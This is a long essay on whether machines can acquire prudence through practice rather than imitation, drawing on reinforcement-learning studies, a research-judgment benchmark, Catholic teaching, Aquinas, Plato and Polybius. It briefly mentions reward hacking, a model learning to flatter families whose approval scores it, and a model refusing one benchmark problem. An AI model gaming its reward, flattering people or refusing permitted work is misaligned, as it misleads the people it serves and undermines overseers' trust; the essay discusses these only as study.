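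Experts often rate a model's advice by reading it, before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgment, and argue that it usually limits the model, which can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer scores that come from results. A cook can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. The junior has the same problem if the senior marks her on a transcript, because he may mark down a plain opening that he would never use himself, even though the family understood her perfectly.

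The ceiling is probably less rigid than they suggest, because people often recognize a good answer they could not have produced. But this works only when people can tell that the answer is good by reading it.

This doesn't show that every learner has to act for itself. The 100 million proofs AlphaProof wrote are themselves records that another program could study. Rogers made the same point about populations, in which someone has to find things out first but not everyone does. To see what a learner gains from its own practice, researchers have to compare it with a similar learner that only copies.

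### Changing the rules after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. SFT is behavior cloning on a chosen set of examples after pre-training. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions included the new values. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

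Every model first learned by imitating some examples. Some copies of each model then imitated more examples, while others learned by trial and error from scores on their own attempts. Both groups used the same amount of computing.

| What changed in the test | Percent correct before further training | After more copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
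| Card values, with cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, with pictures of streets | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More copying made the models worse at every changed task. The copying model scored 1.3 percent, far less than it would have by picking "left" or "right" at random, so it had presumably kept answering "north." Similarly, a junior who has memorized the senior's first question might ask the patient's brother what he already knows, minutes after reading in the chart that the patient doesn't want him told.

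Practice helped much less in some tests than in others. With new card values, the practiced model still failed 85 percent of the time. The model could also revise an answer after a program identified the errors, and this made a large difference. In a separate test with the card game, practice raised the score on the new rule by about 6 points when the model had ten chances to revise, but by only half a point when it had one.

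The practicing models needed to copy examples first. When Chu and colleagues skipped that stage, the model rambled so much that the program could not extract an answer to score, and no run improved. But after too much copying, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the changed rule. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a more general reason for starting with examples. A beginner at the game Go who plays at random almost never wins, and so learns almost nothing from the score. The program AlphaGo therefore started from the games of human experts.

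Copying itself may not have been the problem here. All the examples followed a single rule, so they fit both "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth whatever the instructions say." *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap between the two methods to which examples the learner gets, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it. This remedy is similar to disturbing an expert on purpose so that a robot can see how the expert recovers. If filtering works well enough, practice is only one way to get suitable examples.

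### Learning something new without losing the old

When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at things it could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this happens much less with reinforcement learning than with training a model to copy examples. They trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot's policy to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The models that practiced improved at the new task and stayed nearly as good at the old ones. Copying could produce similar scores on the new task, but those models lost more of their old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

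A toy experiment helps explain this. A small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network initially gives 4 a probability of 70 percent, 2 a probability of 1 percent, the other even digits together 4 percent and the odd digits together 25 percent. In reinforcement learning, it gives its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, so it will mostly keep answering 4. If it instead copies labels from someone who wrote "2," it has to give up 4, even though 4 was already correct.

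The *KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network drops its odd answers and keeps its even ones in proportion, the divergence from its old answers is ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. If it switches to always answering 2, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried another version of the measure, which predicted forgetting slightly better. In the toy experiment, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot, whichever method had trained it. In the language models, it accounted for 71 percent.

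Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether a model could copy answers, without practicing, and still keep its old abilities as well as one that practiced. For the digits, they calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already did. A network that copied those labels forgot even less than one that practiced. They also had one model copy the answers of another that had learned by practice, and the copying model kept as much of its old ability as the model it copied.

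So the learner needed answers close to the ones it would have given anyway, but it did not have to produce them itself. Practice is just a convenient way to get them. The junior could get something similar from a colleague who talks much as she does. If she copies the senior's whole manner instead, she may lose the ease she already has with patients who are not dying.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested small models and say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. They also can't yet explain why models that change more on the new task lose more of their old abilities.

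### One attempt or 256

The results so far concern how well a model keeps and transfers its abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether practice gives a model new ones. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that before practice a model solves problem A in 20 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent, so it averages 11 percent on a first try. Its chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 percent, so it will almost certainly solve both problems. After practice, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its first-try average has risen to 45 percent, but it can't solve more than one of the two problems however often it tries.

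Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Practiced models did better with one attempt, but unpracticed models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a larger model given 128 attempts scored about 9 points higher without practice than with it. In another experiment, practice raised the share of training problems that a model solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but lowered the share it could solve in 256 attempts.

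The unpracticed model might have reached its right answers by lucky guesses, so the researchers read its working. It got 25 of the hardest school problems right at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The practiced model also tended to write solutions that the unpracticed model was quite likely to write. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

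Copying a stronger model gave the opposite result. A model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, beat the unpracticed model no matter how many attempts each was given. In this comparison, models gained abilities from watching an expert but not from practicing alone. But DeepSeek-R1 had practiced a great deal itself, so its solutions were partly a record of another system's trial and error.

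Yue and colleagues' measure assumes that someone can tell which of the 256 attempts is right. A program can do this for a piece of code, but the junior gets only one attempt with each family, so nobody can pick the right one out of 256 for her. Aristotle's pupil who writes a correct sentence by luck is like the unpracticed model, since a settled ability means getting it right when it matters. Greater reliability is therefore a large part of what we would want from practice in prudence, even if practice adds no new ideas.

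The loss of problem B would still matter, just as it would matter if practice with ordinary families made the junior dependable but also made her lose the unusual response that one family in fifty needs.

Later research found similar narrowing, but also ways around it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a model that proposed ways to improve AI training and was rewarded according to how well they worked. This improved its average idea but not its best, because the model settled on simple ones. But a program that repeatedly generated ideas, tested them and built on the best found, within ten rounds, a training method that scored 69.4 percent, against 48.0 for the standard one. This was also trial and error, but the results guided the search instead of making the model more likely to repeat whatever had worked.

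*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that practice can extend what a model can do if it follows a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues suspected that their models had explored too little, and that longer exchanges with an environment might produce something new. Their results apply to the training methods of early 2025, so they don't show that practice can never extend a model's abilities.

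### Learning from results without a score

A learner can also act and see what happens without being scored. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) with language models on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, planning trips and finding objects in a house described in text.

The method began with an expert's demonstrations. At each step, the model proposed some actions the expert had not taken, and a program carried them out and recorded what followed. If the model entered an invalid date on a booking site, for example, it got an error message but no rating of how good or bad the result was.

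The model used these results in one of two ways. In the first, it learned to predict the result of each action, and then copied the expert as usual. In the second, it compared its own result with the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learned from the explanation and the action together. If a customer wants a red shirt for at most $20 and the model clicks on one for $30, it might write that the color is right but the price is over the limit.

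Both methods beat plain copying for all three models in all eight environments, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to more than 18. One small model's success rate at shopping rose from 41.8 to 60.2 percent when it learned to predict results. Another model's success rate at trip planning rose from 17.2 to 32.2 percent when it learned by writing explanations. In the shopping task, a model trained this way on one-eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that copied all of them. When the researchers added reinforcement learning in three of the environments, models that had started with this kind of experience still did better.

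Zhang and colleagues had a model write reasons for an expert's actions without trying any alternatives, then learn from those reasons. Its success rate at shopping fell from 47.3 percent to 25.0 percent. When the explanations were based on what its own actions had led to, the rate rose to 58.2 percent. A junior who makes up reasons for everything the senior does, without ever finding out what else could have happened, may be worse off than if she had just copied him.

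This separates the four parts of acting in a new way. The model chose the alternative acts and saw their outcomes, but it did so in situations the expert had reached, and it didn't bear the consequences. It usually went only one step off the expert's path, so it learned what a mistake looks like but little about where a series of mistakes leads.

Whether the model made the mistakes itself may not matter. Researchers could test this by giving one model the record of another's mistakes. The record would probably be less useful if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

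### Choosing which experiment to run

The tasks so far mostly test whether a model can reach a known goal. Prudence also involves deciding what is worth trying when time is short and information is poor. Research takes this kind of judgment, because each experiment uses up some of the budget and a bad one yields little information.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured it on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a model. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate program wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill did not count. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

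Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, though it refused to work on one of the eight problems. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing to reach a given score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by the expert. The efficiency of leading models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models still had some weaknesses in judgment. The strongest human researchers first checked how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also tended to test several changes together, while people usually tested one at a time.

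Jaffe and Sherburn also made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, reason more while its experiments ran. It began writing down numerical predictions of the results and deciding in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Dewey recommended much the same practice to onlookers. The model became about 1.4 times as efficient, though this may be chance because there were so few tasks.

Neither the models nor the experts produced very original solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found no components new to the research literature. The experts' solutions had none either. Most of them combined known methods, and 8 percent modified one. On these problems, good judgment seems to have consisted mainly of choosing well among familiar ideas.

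Researchers gave AI agents 140 tasks that each called for a better version of one part of a machine-learning system. The agents were far from reliably beating the methods that people had designed, and they found it easier to tune a method than to invent one.

The two results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at choosing which of several known approaches to test next and still not think of an approach that nobody has described. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that such systems lack the creativity and judgment for open-ended research, and suggests that more targeted training might supply them.

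TasteVal doesn't show where the models' judgment came from, because they had learned from both text and practice. Jaffe and Sherburn think this judgment may be a by-product of general progress, since companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments well.

### When nobody can check the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, a program could quickly check whether the model had succeeded. The models' performance may depend heavily on this feedback. On four of the problems in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to decide for themselves how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0 and the older Opus 4.5 both became about half as efficient. The drop could be due to chance, and the human experts never tried the harder version, so they might have slowed down just as much. But Opus 4.5 mostly built its own tests from its training data, and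 these often predicted the real score poorly.

Sun and van der Schaar point out that, unlike mathematics and programming, most tasks people give language models have no rule for scoring the answers. Developers therefore build a score from human judgments, for example by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training another model to predict their choices. The language model then practices against this score, which still comes from human records. If the people who gave the judgments were wrong about what comforts a widow, practice will train the model to make the same mistake.

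Even research has this problem when the work is hard to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton treat experienced researchers' preferences as the best available standard for judging which proposal is better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. This is prejudgment in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the researchers choose without seeing how the projects turn out.

Silver and Sutton would reply that people can supply scores based on results, by reporting how a cake tasted or whether a headache went away. They also propose using later feedback from users to correct a score that turns out to reward the wrong thing. Some of the junior's work could be scored this way. The morning after a conversation, someone could ask the family what the scan had shown. It would be even easier to check whether she phoned the patient's son as she promised.

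But the family's gratitude is a poor guide to whether she was honest and kind. So is their anger, which may last a month if she told them the truth. By the time they see it differently, many other events will have affected how they feel about that evening. A model that practices for their approval could learn to flatter them.

Practice with real people is also slow, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge physical experience is in general. A doctor who talked to families day and night, for half an hour each, would need about 5,700 years to have as many conversations as AlphaProof generated proofs. A model can talk to many families at once, but it would then make its early mistakes with thousands of people who have just had terrible news.

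Developers could use simulated families instead, and adapt Chu and colleagues' test to compare practice with copying. One copy of a model would learn from transcripts of good conversations, and another would lead conversations itself and learn from its scores. In training, every patient would want the family to know everything. In the test, some patients would not want a brother told, and the model's instructions would include this. If the model that practiced respected these patients' wishes and the model that copied still told the brother, practice would have taught something closer to judgment than to a script.

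Practice is limited if another language model plays the family, because the tears and questions it produces come from human writing, as does its rating of the conversation. The practicing model could still become more reliable, as the models did at mathematics, but it could not learn that real families react in some way nobody has written about.

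## Can a machine bear the consequences of what it does?

If developers got around this limit, they could let a model speak to real families and score it on what each family had understood and how it was coping a month later. The model would choose its own words, deal with whatever they led to and receive information about the outcome. Of the four things that separate acting from watching, only the last, bearing the consequences, would be in doubt. The junior doctor may lie awake over a conversation she handled badly, and the complaint carries her name, whereas the model would receive a low score from a program.

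One argument against prudence in machines rests on this difference:

1. Learners acquire prudence from outcomes that matter to them.
2. A score in training does not matter to the machine.
3. So a machine that acts and receives scores still lacks the experience that prudence requires.

Catholic writers have come close to making this argument. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, says that people's intelligence grows out of bodily, emotional and social experience. Machine learning, it says, is fundamentally different because it relies on data, including records of human experience. People can learn a great deal from an illness or a reconciliation, and according to the note, no device that works only with data can match this. It adds that only a human being is a moral agent who makes decisions freely, "accepts their consequences,"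 and can discern with prudence.

Some of this applies better to a model that has only read than to one that has practiced. The note also says AI has no body, which is true of a chatbot but less clearly of a robot that drops a ring and has to pick it up.

Pope Leo took a similar view in an encyclical presented in May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching (Global Sisters Report). Leo writes that artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences," feel no joy or pain and do not mature through relationships (quoted in The Catholic Herald, 2026). He also says that they have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences."

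### Three ways to bear a consequence

Leo mentions several things here that don't always occur together. People can bear a consequence by being changed by it, by being worse off for it, or by having to answer for it. A man who pays a speeding fine and drives home just as fast is worse off but has not changed. If the junior's clumsy opening upsets nobody, she may still begin differently next time, so it has changed her and left her hardly worse off. Parents who pay for a window their daughter broke are answering for something they didn't do.

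A low score in training changes a language model, but developers usually stop adjusting the model after they release it. If it says something cruel to a widow in March, it is about as likely to say the same to another widow in April, unless the developers train a new version on records of what went wrong. The new version then learns from the old one's mistake, much as hospital doctors learned from the decisions of colleagues who had handed over their patients.

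Philosophers dispute whether a model can be worse off. Legal responsibility for what a model does falls on the people and companies that make and use it, not on the model.

The argument works only if "matter" means the same thing in both premises. If an outcome matters to a learner whenever it changes the learner, the second premise is false for any model in training, since training changes the model. So a defender of the argument has to mean that the outcome leaves the learner worse off, or that the learner must answer for it, and has to show that people can't acquire prudence without such outcomes.

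### Outcomes that fall on other people

People often learn from outcomes that do them little harm. Heart surgeons in Massachusetts seemed to improve after their colleagues' patients died, and the hospice nurse learned from other people's losses what grieving families need.

A defender can reply that these people cared about what happened. Dewey thought that onlookers also have to care what happens, and a surgeon who hears that a colleague's patient has died probably does. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the first premise, because the learner now only has to care about the outcome instead of suffering from it. The question about machines then becomes whether they can care about anyone, rather than whether anything can hurt them.

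Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, are optimistic about virtue in machines, but one of their remarks could help the defender. They consider letting a machine practice on staged versions of dangerous moral situations, but point out that removing the danger makes the situations less realistic, so what the machine learns may not carry over to real ones. However, this could be true even if nothing is ever at stake for the machine, because the actors in the staged situation have nothing to lose. An actor playing a woman who is about to lose her father will probably react differently from a woman who really is.

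Courts go further and try to ensure that the person who decides has no stake in the result. In the United States, a federal judge must step aside if they own even one share in a company that is a party to the case. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried a man for possessing liquor stood to collect a twelve-dollar fee only if he convicted him. Nobody argued that this stake improved the mayor's judgment, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in part because of it.

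Having a stake in the outcome can distort what people learn as well as what they decide. The players in the Swedish number games gave their own group's results too much weight, and something similar could happen to the junior. Suppose a family complains that she was too blunt, and she spends an unpleasant month dealing with the complaint. She may then be vague with the next ten families, even though some of them need a plain answer, because she would suffer badly from another complaint but not from their confusion.

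Judges still have to answer for their decisions, because they generally give their reasons in public and a higher court can overturn them. But the losing side normally can't sue the judge for damages, so judges can be answerable without suffering much themselves. They may also miss chances to learn. A judge who sends a child to live with an aunt may never hear how the child got on, and she needs to know that to get better at such decisions. Cutting her pay whenever a child did badly would be a poor substitute for that knowledge, and might only teach her to avoid difficult cases.

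The comparison with judges has limits. Judges mostly settle other people's disputes, whereas prudence also covers a person's own life, where nobody can recuse themselves. Judges have also had lives of their own, and perhaps someone who had never lost anything could not understand what a prison sentence takes away. The Vatican note fits this version of the argument best, because it refers to a whole personal history of intellectual and moral formation, not to a stake in each decision. The example of judges can't refute this version, because all judges had such a history, and much to lose, before they became judges.

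### Is a low score anything like pain?

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a low score changes a model's behavior much as pain changes a person's. A child who has touched a hot stove avoids it afterwards, and a model that gets a low score for an answer becomes less likely to give that answer again.

One medical case shows why pain teaches so well. The surgeon Paul Brand treated people who injured their hands without noticing because leprosy had destroyed the nerves. His team made gloves with sensors that sounded a warning when the pressure became dangerous. Patients who wanted to finish what they were doing ignored it. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, but some patients switched the device off before doing anything that would trigger it.

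The sound carried much of the information that pain does, but patients could disregard it. A model in training can't disregard its score, because the training program adjusts the model automatically. In this respect, a score is more like pain than like Brand's warning sound. (There is even a parallel to switching off the device. Berberich and Diepold discuss reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to a high score that its developers did not intend.)

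A low score can change a machine's behavior the way punishment changes a person's, but that does not make the score bad for the machine. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and succeeds twice. If developers give 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above average and each failure 0.5 below. If they give 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, the average is −0.5, but the differences from it are the same. Some common training methods use only these differences, so a model trained with them learns the same thing whether developers reward success or punish failure.

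For a person, a year of small rewards would be very different from a year of small punishments, even if both taught the same lesson. So we can't tell whether training was good or bad for a learner from what it learned. The comparison with pain therefore can't show that scores matter to machines, though they still might.

Many people would say that there is a further requirement for an outcome to matter, which is that the learner feels something. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a paper on self-driving cars, takes this view and adds that artificial agents lack felt experience by design. The added claim goes too far, because engineers choose a model's structure and training but not whether it feels anything, and there is no agreed test for whether it does.

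*Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024) offers a reason that does not depend only on feeling. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, natural things have goals that belong to their nature, so an oak that gets no water is worse off even though it feels nothing. A program's goals come from its designers, so when a chess program loses, perhaps only the people who wanted it to win have missed a goal.

People get many of their goals from others too. The junior cares about honesty partly because her parents did. But Tabaczek holds that human beings also have an ultimate goal that belongs to their nature, which they consciously discover and freely choose. A machine, on this view, is an assembly of parts directed toward a goal only because someone arranged it that way. This contrast rests on the belief that an immaterial soul makes a human body what it is, and readers who reject that belief have less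 reason to accept it.

Tabaczek also concedes that, for Aquinas, "appetite" can mean any inclination toward what suits a thing's nature, even if the thing is not aware of it. Inanimate objects, including AI, might have appetite in this sense.

Berberich and Diepold think a machine could have a good of its own. Aristotle's word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, means living well, not a pleasant feeling, so they do not see a machine's lack of happy feelings as an obstacle. They suggest that if a machine could reason and form a character, its good would probably be to use those abilities excellently. By that standard, a badly handled conversation would be the machine's own failure, not just a disappointment to its developers.

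They admit that this standard is hard to turn into a score. They expect moral feedback to come from three sources. Other people react badly to wrongdoing, which serves as a low score. The learner can also review and criticize its own actions. Finally, it can watch people of excellent character. In a method called inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes such a person, works out what score they seem to be trying to raise, and then practices raising that score.

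So Berberich and Diepold count both a stranger's annoyance and one's own self-reproach as feedback. This covers much of what the junior learns from a bad conversation. It fits Williams's lorry driver less well, because he has no mistake to correct. Berberich and Diepold explicitly set aside whether a machine would have real morality or only simulate it, so they do not claim to show that the score would matter to the machine.

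### Who gives the order?

Other writers put more weight on taking responsibility for an act. In *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, Peirats and Arteaga (2026) ask which of Aquinas's three acts of prudence AI can help with. They think AI has a legitimate and powerful role in taking counsel, where it can find and compare possible means, and that it is very good at judging ordinary cases. But they reserve command, the chief of the three acts, for a person. They think a machine can carry out a process but can't command, because it has no will, doesn't take responsibility for the act and isn't affected by the consequences.

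In the hospital, a model could remind the junior that the patient does not want his brother told, suggest several ways to begin the conversation and predict how the family might react to each. She would then choose one, say it herself and be responsible for what she said.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it mainly concerns who should decide, not who has learned to decide well. The junior is answerable on her first day, before she has learned much, while a machine could have learned a great deal and still be the wrong one to decide, because a family could not hold it to account. Being answerable may make the junior think harder, since she knows she will have to face the family in the morning, but she still has to learn what to say to them.

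The Vatican note likewise places ultimate responsibility on the people who make decisions with AI. It adds that the results of their decisions may become clear only in the medium or long term, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. Peirats and Arteaga oppose making robots legal persons, partly because manufacturers and users could then escape blame.

They also recognize that putting a person in charge is not enough. European law requires that people be able to override AI systems used for high-risk purposes, and it warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. They think a doctor who approves whatever the system proposes, because she is afraid to contradict it, has given up her responsibility. She would still have to answer the complaint. So someone can be answerable for an order without really giving it, and a hospital that wants its doctors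 to practice commanding has to make sure they sometimes say no.

Peirats and Arteaga also make an argument about learning. Aquinas distinguished good judgment under common rules from a rarer ability to judge cases in which following the common rule would be unjust. They argue that AI lacks the second ability because it depends on past data, and they cite its failures on unfamiliar data as evidence.

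People do badly in unfamiliar situations too, which is why the junior didn't know what to do when the patient's daughter walked out. Some models also get better at handling such situations with practice. In the navigation test by Chu and colleagues, reinforcement learning in one city made a model much better at navigating others. Navigating a new city is very different from recognizing an unjust rule, so this doesn't show that machines can recognize moral exceptions. But it does suggest that trouble with unfamiliar data is a matter of degree rather than a sign that machines lack some ability altogether.

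Peirats and Arteaga also say that a machine can't improve morally because it does not doubt. But the learner that Goel and colleagues designed stops when it can no longer predict what the expert would do, as a doubtful person should, though it may not feel uncertain.

### Would having something to lose help?

Giving machines something to lose might not be enough to make them prudent. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machines lack something else that practical wisdom requires, the ability to know when to break a rule and what to do instead. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn good habits from a large set of praiseworthy decisions. It would then have the morality of a nice teenager, who means well and usually does the right thing in routine situations. But on their reading of Aristotle, nobody can reduce a wise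 person's ability to depart from rules to another rule, or produce it by generalizing from cases.

One of their examples is a choice between honesty and kindness, which is also the junior's problem. Suppose a machine has learned honesty from one set of examples and kindness from another. To decide which comes first with this family, it might need a third set, showing which value won in other conflicts. But it would then need to know when to follow the third set. The only rule that covers every case is to do what a wise person would do, which doesn't help anyone who isn't already wise.

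In a lighter example, someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day gets the chance to see a favorite band, which would mean a night away. Groff and Symons think many adults would forgive a broken promise here, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. They expect a machine to be as rigid as the teenager.

The problem of the third set is less serious than it looks. A program could learn from whole conversations in which experienced doctors had to balance honesty and kindness, rather than learning the two separately and then needing something to rank them. Groff and Symons would answer that this is still generalizing from cases, and that new situations will keep arising that no set of cases covers. But wise people also meet new situations with limited experience. Groff and Symons say people cultivate practical wisdom over time. If people do this partly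 by going through cases, as Aristotle's remarks about experience suggest, we need to know what they get from the cases that a machine could not.

The example of the teenager also counts against the argument from consequences. Teenagers have bodies, feel pain and embarrassment, and get blamed when things go wrong. If they still lack practical wisdom, then bearing consequences is not enough to produce it, and is at most one of several things needed, the rest of which take time.

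Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp also concluded in 2022 that machines can't be virtuous, though Tabaczek reports that they think AI systems can behave virtuously. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* builds on their view that virtuous people experience their situation, including their reasons for acting well, from the inside. A machine that feels nothing could do exactly what a virtuous person would do, but on this view it would not do so for the right reasons.

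Tabaczek reaches a similar conclusion but is more willing to use the word "virtue." On a minimal definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition, acquired through repeated action, that makes an agent better at using one of its powers. A machine might meet that definition. Tabaczek therefore suggests the term "machine prudence" for, for example, a medical system that combines a patient's data with predictions about the future and chooses a suitable therapy. This would be an analogue of human prudence, which on Tabaczek's account also requires at least an intuitive grasp of human nature and its ultimate purpose.

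Much of this disagreement comes from two ways of judging virtue that Ohlhorst (2025) distinguishes in *Virtues for AI*. Some philosophers call a disposition a virtue if it reliably produces good results, as a skilled archer reliably hits the target. Others require good motives. Ohlhorst thinks machines can more easily have virtues of the first kind, and that many existing systems lack the resources for the second.

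If reliability is what matters, the first premise is a claim about how well learners perform, so evidence can count against it. It implies that a model with nothing at stake will fail families in ways that experienced doctors would not. Researchers could look for such failures by adding a model's conversations to the blind test suggested for junior doctors. If they found none across many varied conversations, it would be hard to maintain that prudence must come from outcomes that matter to the learner.

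If motives count as well, good results in such a test would not be enough, because Constantinescu and Crisp already allow that a machine might behave as a virtuous person does. A machine's motives could also matter to a family. A widow may think the words she heard that evening were perfectly chosen and still be upset to learn that the machine that chose them did not care whether her husband lived.

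## Should anyone learn by doing wrong?

Learners who act make mistakes, and other people often suffer for them. If a machine handles a conversation with a widow badly, that is bad for her, whatever it does to the machine. So even if acting teaches something that watching can't, some things may not be worth learning that way.

### Plato's doctor and judge

In the *Republic*, Plato thought that judges should learn about injustice without taking part in it, though doctors should experience illness themselves. Glaucon suggests that the best doctors will have treated the most people, healthy and sick, and that the best judges will have mixed with all kinds of men. Socrates replies that the best doctor has studied medicine and seen very sick people since childhood, and has also had every disease himself. The best judge, however, had nothing to do with injustice when he was young and learned about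 it late in life by observing it in other people.

Socrates' reason is that a doctor heals bodies with his mind, so a weak body does not make him worse at his job. A judge governs other people's souls with his own soul, and Socrates says that a mind that is or has been evil can't treat anything well.

This way of training judges has a cost, which Socrates admits. Good people are easy to deceive when they are young, because they have no pattern of wickedness in themselves to compare others with. So the judge must be old. (Socrates does not mention the people who lose their cases to a clever liar before the judge has learned enough.)

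A man who has done many wrongs is quick to suspect others. He does well among people like himself, but among good people he looks stupid, because he distrusts them and can't recognize an honest character. He and others think he is wise because he meets more bad people than good ones. If nine out of ten people he deals with are crooks, he can suspect everyone and be right 90 percent of the time, while misjudging every honest person.

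Suppose a dying man's nephew wants him to sign over his house. A doctor who has cheated her own relatives might see at once what the nephew is doing. But she might also suspect the man's daughter, who asks about money because she has to pay for a funeral.

Socrates does not mention that the doctor and the judge also differ in whom their experience harms. A doctor who has had pneumonia suffered it himself, but a judge who has stolen took something from somebody else, so even if stealing made people better judges, they would have learned by harming others.

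The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a mind that *has been* evil is no use either. A man who still admires his own tricks may not know what being honest is like, but a reformed man knows what it is like to be honest and to be dishonest. LibreTexts' *Doctors and Judges*, a set of teaching notes, points out that Socrates seems to assume injustice permanently damages the young. It also raises the question of how he might answer someone who thinks the best judges used to be unjust. People in treatment for drug abuse need to trust that their counselors know what they are going through, and offenders may need the same from those who work with them.

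Socrates could answer that a counselor and a judge do different jobs. A former thief may be good at getting thieves to talk and still not be the right person to decide who is lying.

### Why Peter was allowed to fall

Aquinas thought that having done wrong could make someone a better religious leader. In his commentary on Hebrews, excerpted in Catena Bible's *Hebrews 5:7*, he says that a high priest needs compassion both for people who go wrong through ignorance and for those who do so knowingly, and that the priest's own weakness gives him a reason to feel it. Aquinas says this is why God permitted the apostle Peter to fall. Peter had promised to stand by Jesus, but on the night before the crucifixion he said three times that he did not know him. Christ still set him over the other apostles.

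He supports this with a biblical verse that advises people to judge their neighbor's disposition by their own. Plato's wrongdoer does this and misjudges honest people. But Peter had also been loyal, and according to the Gospels he wept when he realized what he had done. He could recognize both loyalty and cowardice in others.

This does not make wrongdoing a good form of training. Aquinas says that God permitted Peter's fall, not that Peter was right to deny Jesus or did it to become kinder. He also thought that Christ gained compassion from temptation and suffering without ever sinning, so wrongdoing can't be the only way to gain it. In the same passage, he says that a priest in mortal sin should not celebrate Mass, so a wrong disqualifies someone from his work until he repents of it, though it may help him in that work afterwards.

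Suppose the junior doctor once forgot to order a test, told the family that the laboratory had lost the sample, and admitted the lie the next day. She may now be gentler with a student who does the same, and quicker to notice when it happens. But the family spent a night angry with laboratory staff who had done nothing wrong, and she could have learned most of what the experience taught her from a colleague who told her about a lie of his own.

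### Other people's shipwrecks

The Greek historian Polybius, who wrote in the second century BC, would have recommended the colleague's story. After describing how the Roman general Regulus lost his army in North Africa, he says in a passage quoted in *Learning from the Mistakes of Others* (2021) that people can improve through their own misfortunes or through other people's. They learn more vividly from their own, but are harmed in the process, so nobody should choose that way if they can avoid it. He concludes that the best education for real life is the experience people gain from serious history. He calls this experience *empeiria*, the same word Aristotle uses, and he clearly thought that people could get it by reading.

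Polybius admired the Romans for learning from their own setbacks. *Learning from Experience* (Moore 2017) shows how often this comes up in his history. Polybius says that Lycurgus designed Sparta's constitution by reasoning and foresight, without suffering for it, while the Romans reached much the same result through many struggles. In their first war with Carthage, they lost a sea battle at Drepana because their ships were heavy and their crews unskilled. They then built lighter ships, trained the crews and won the war.

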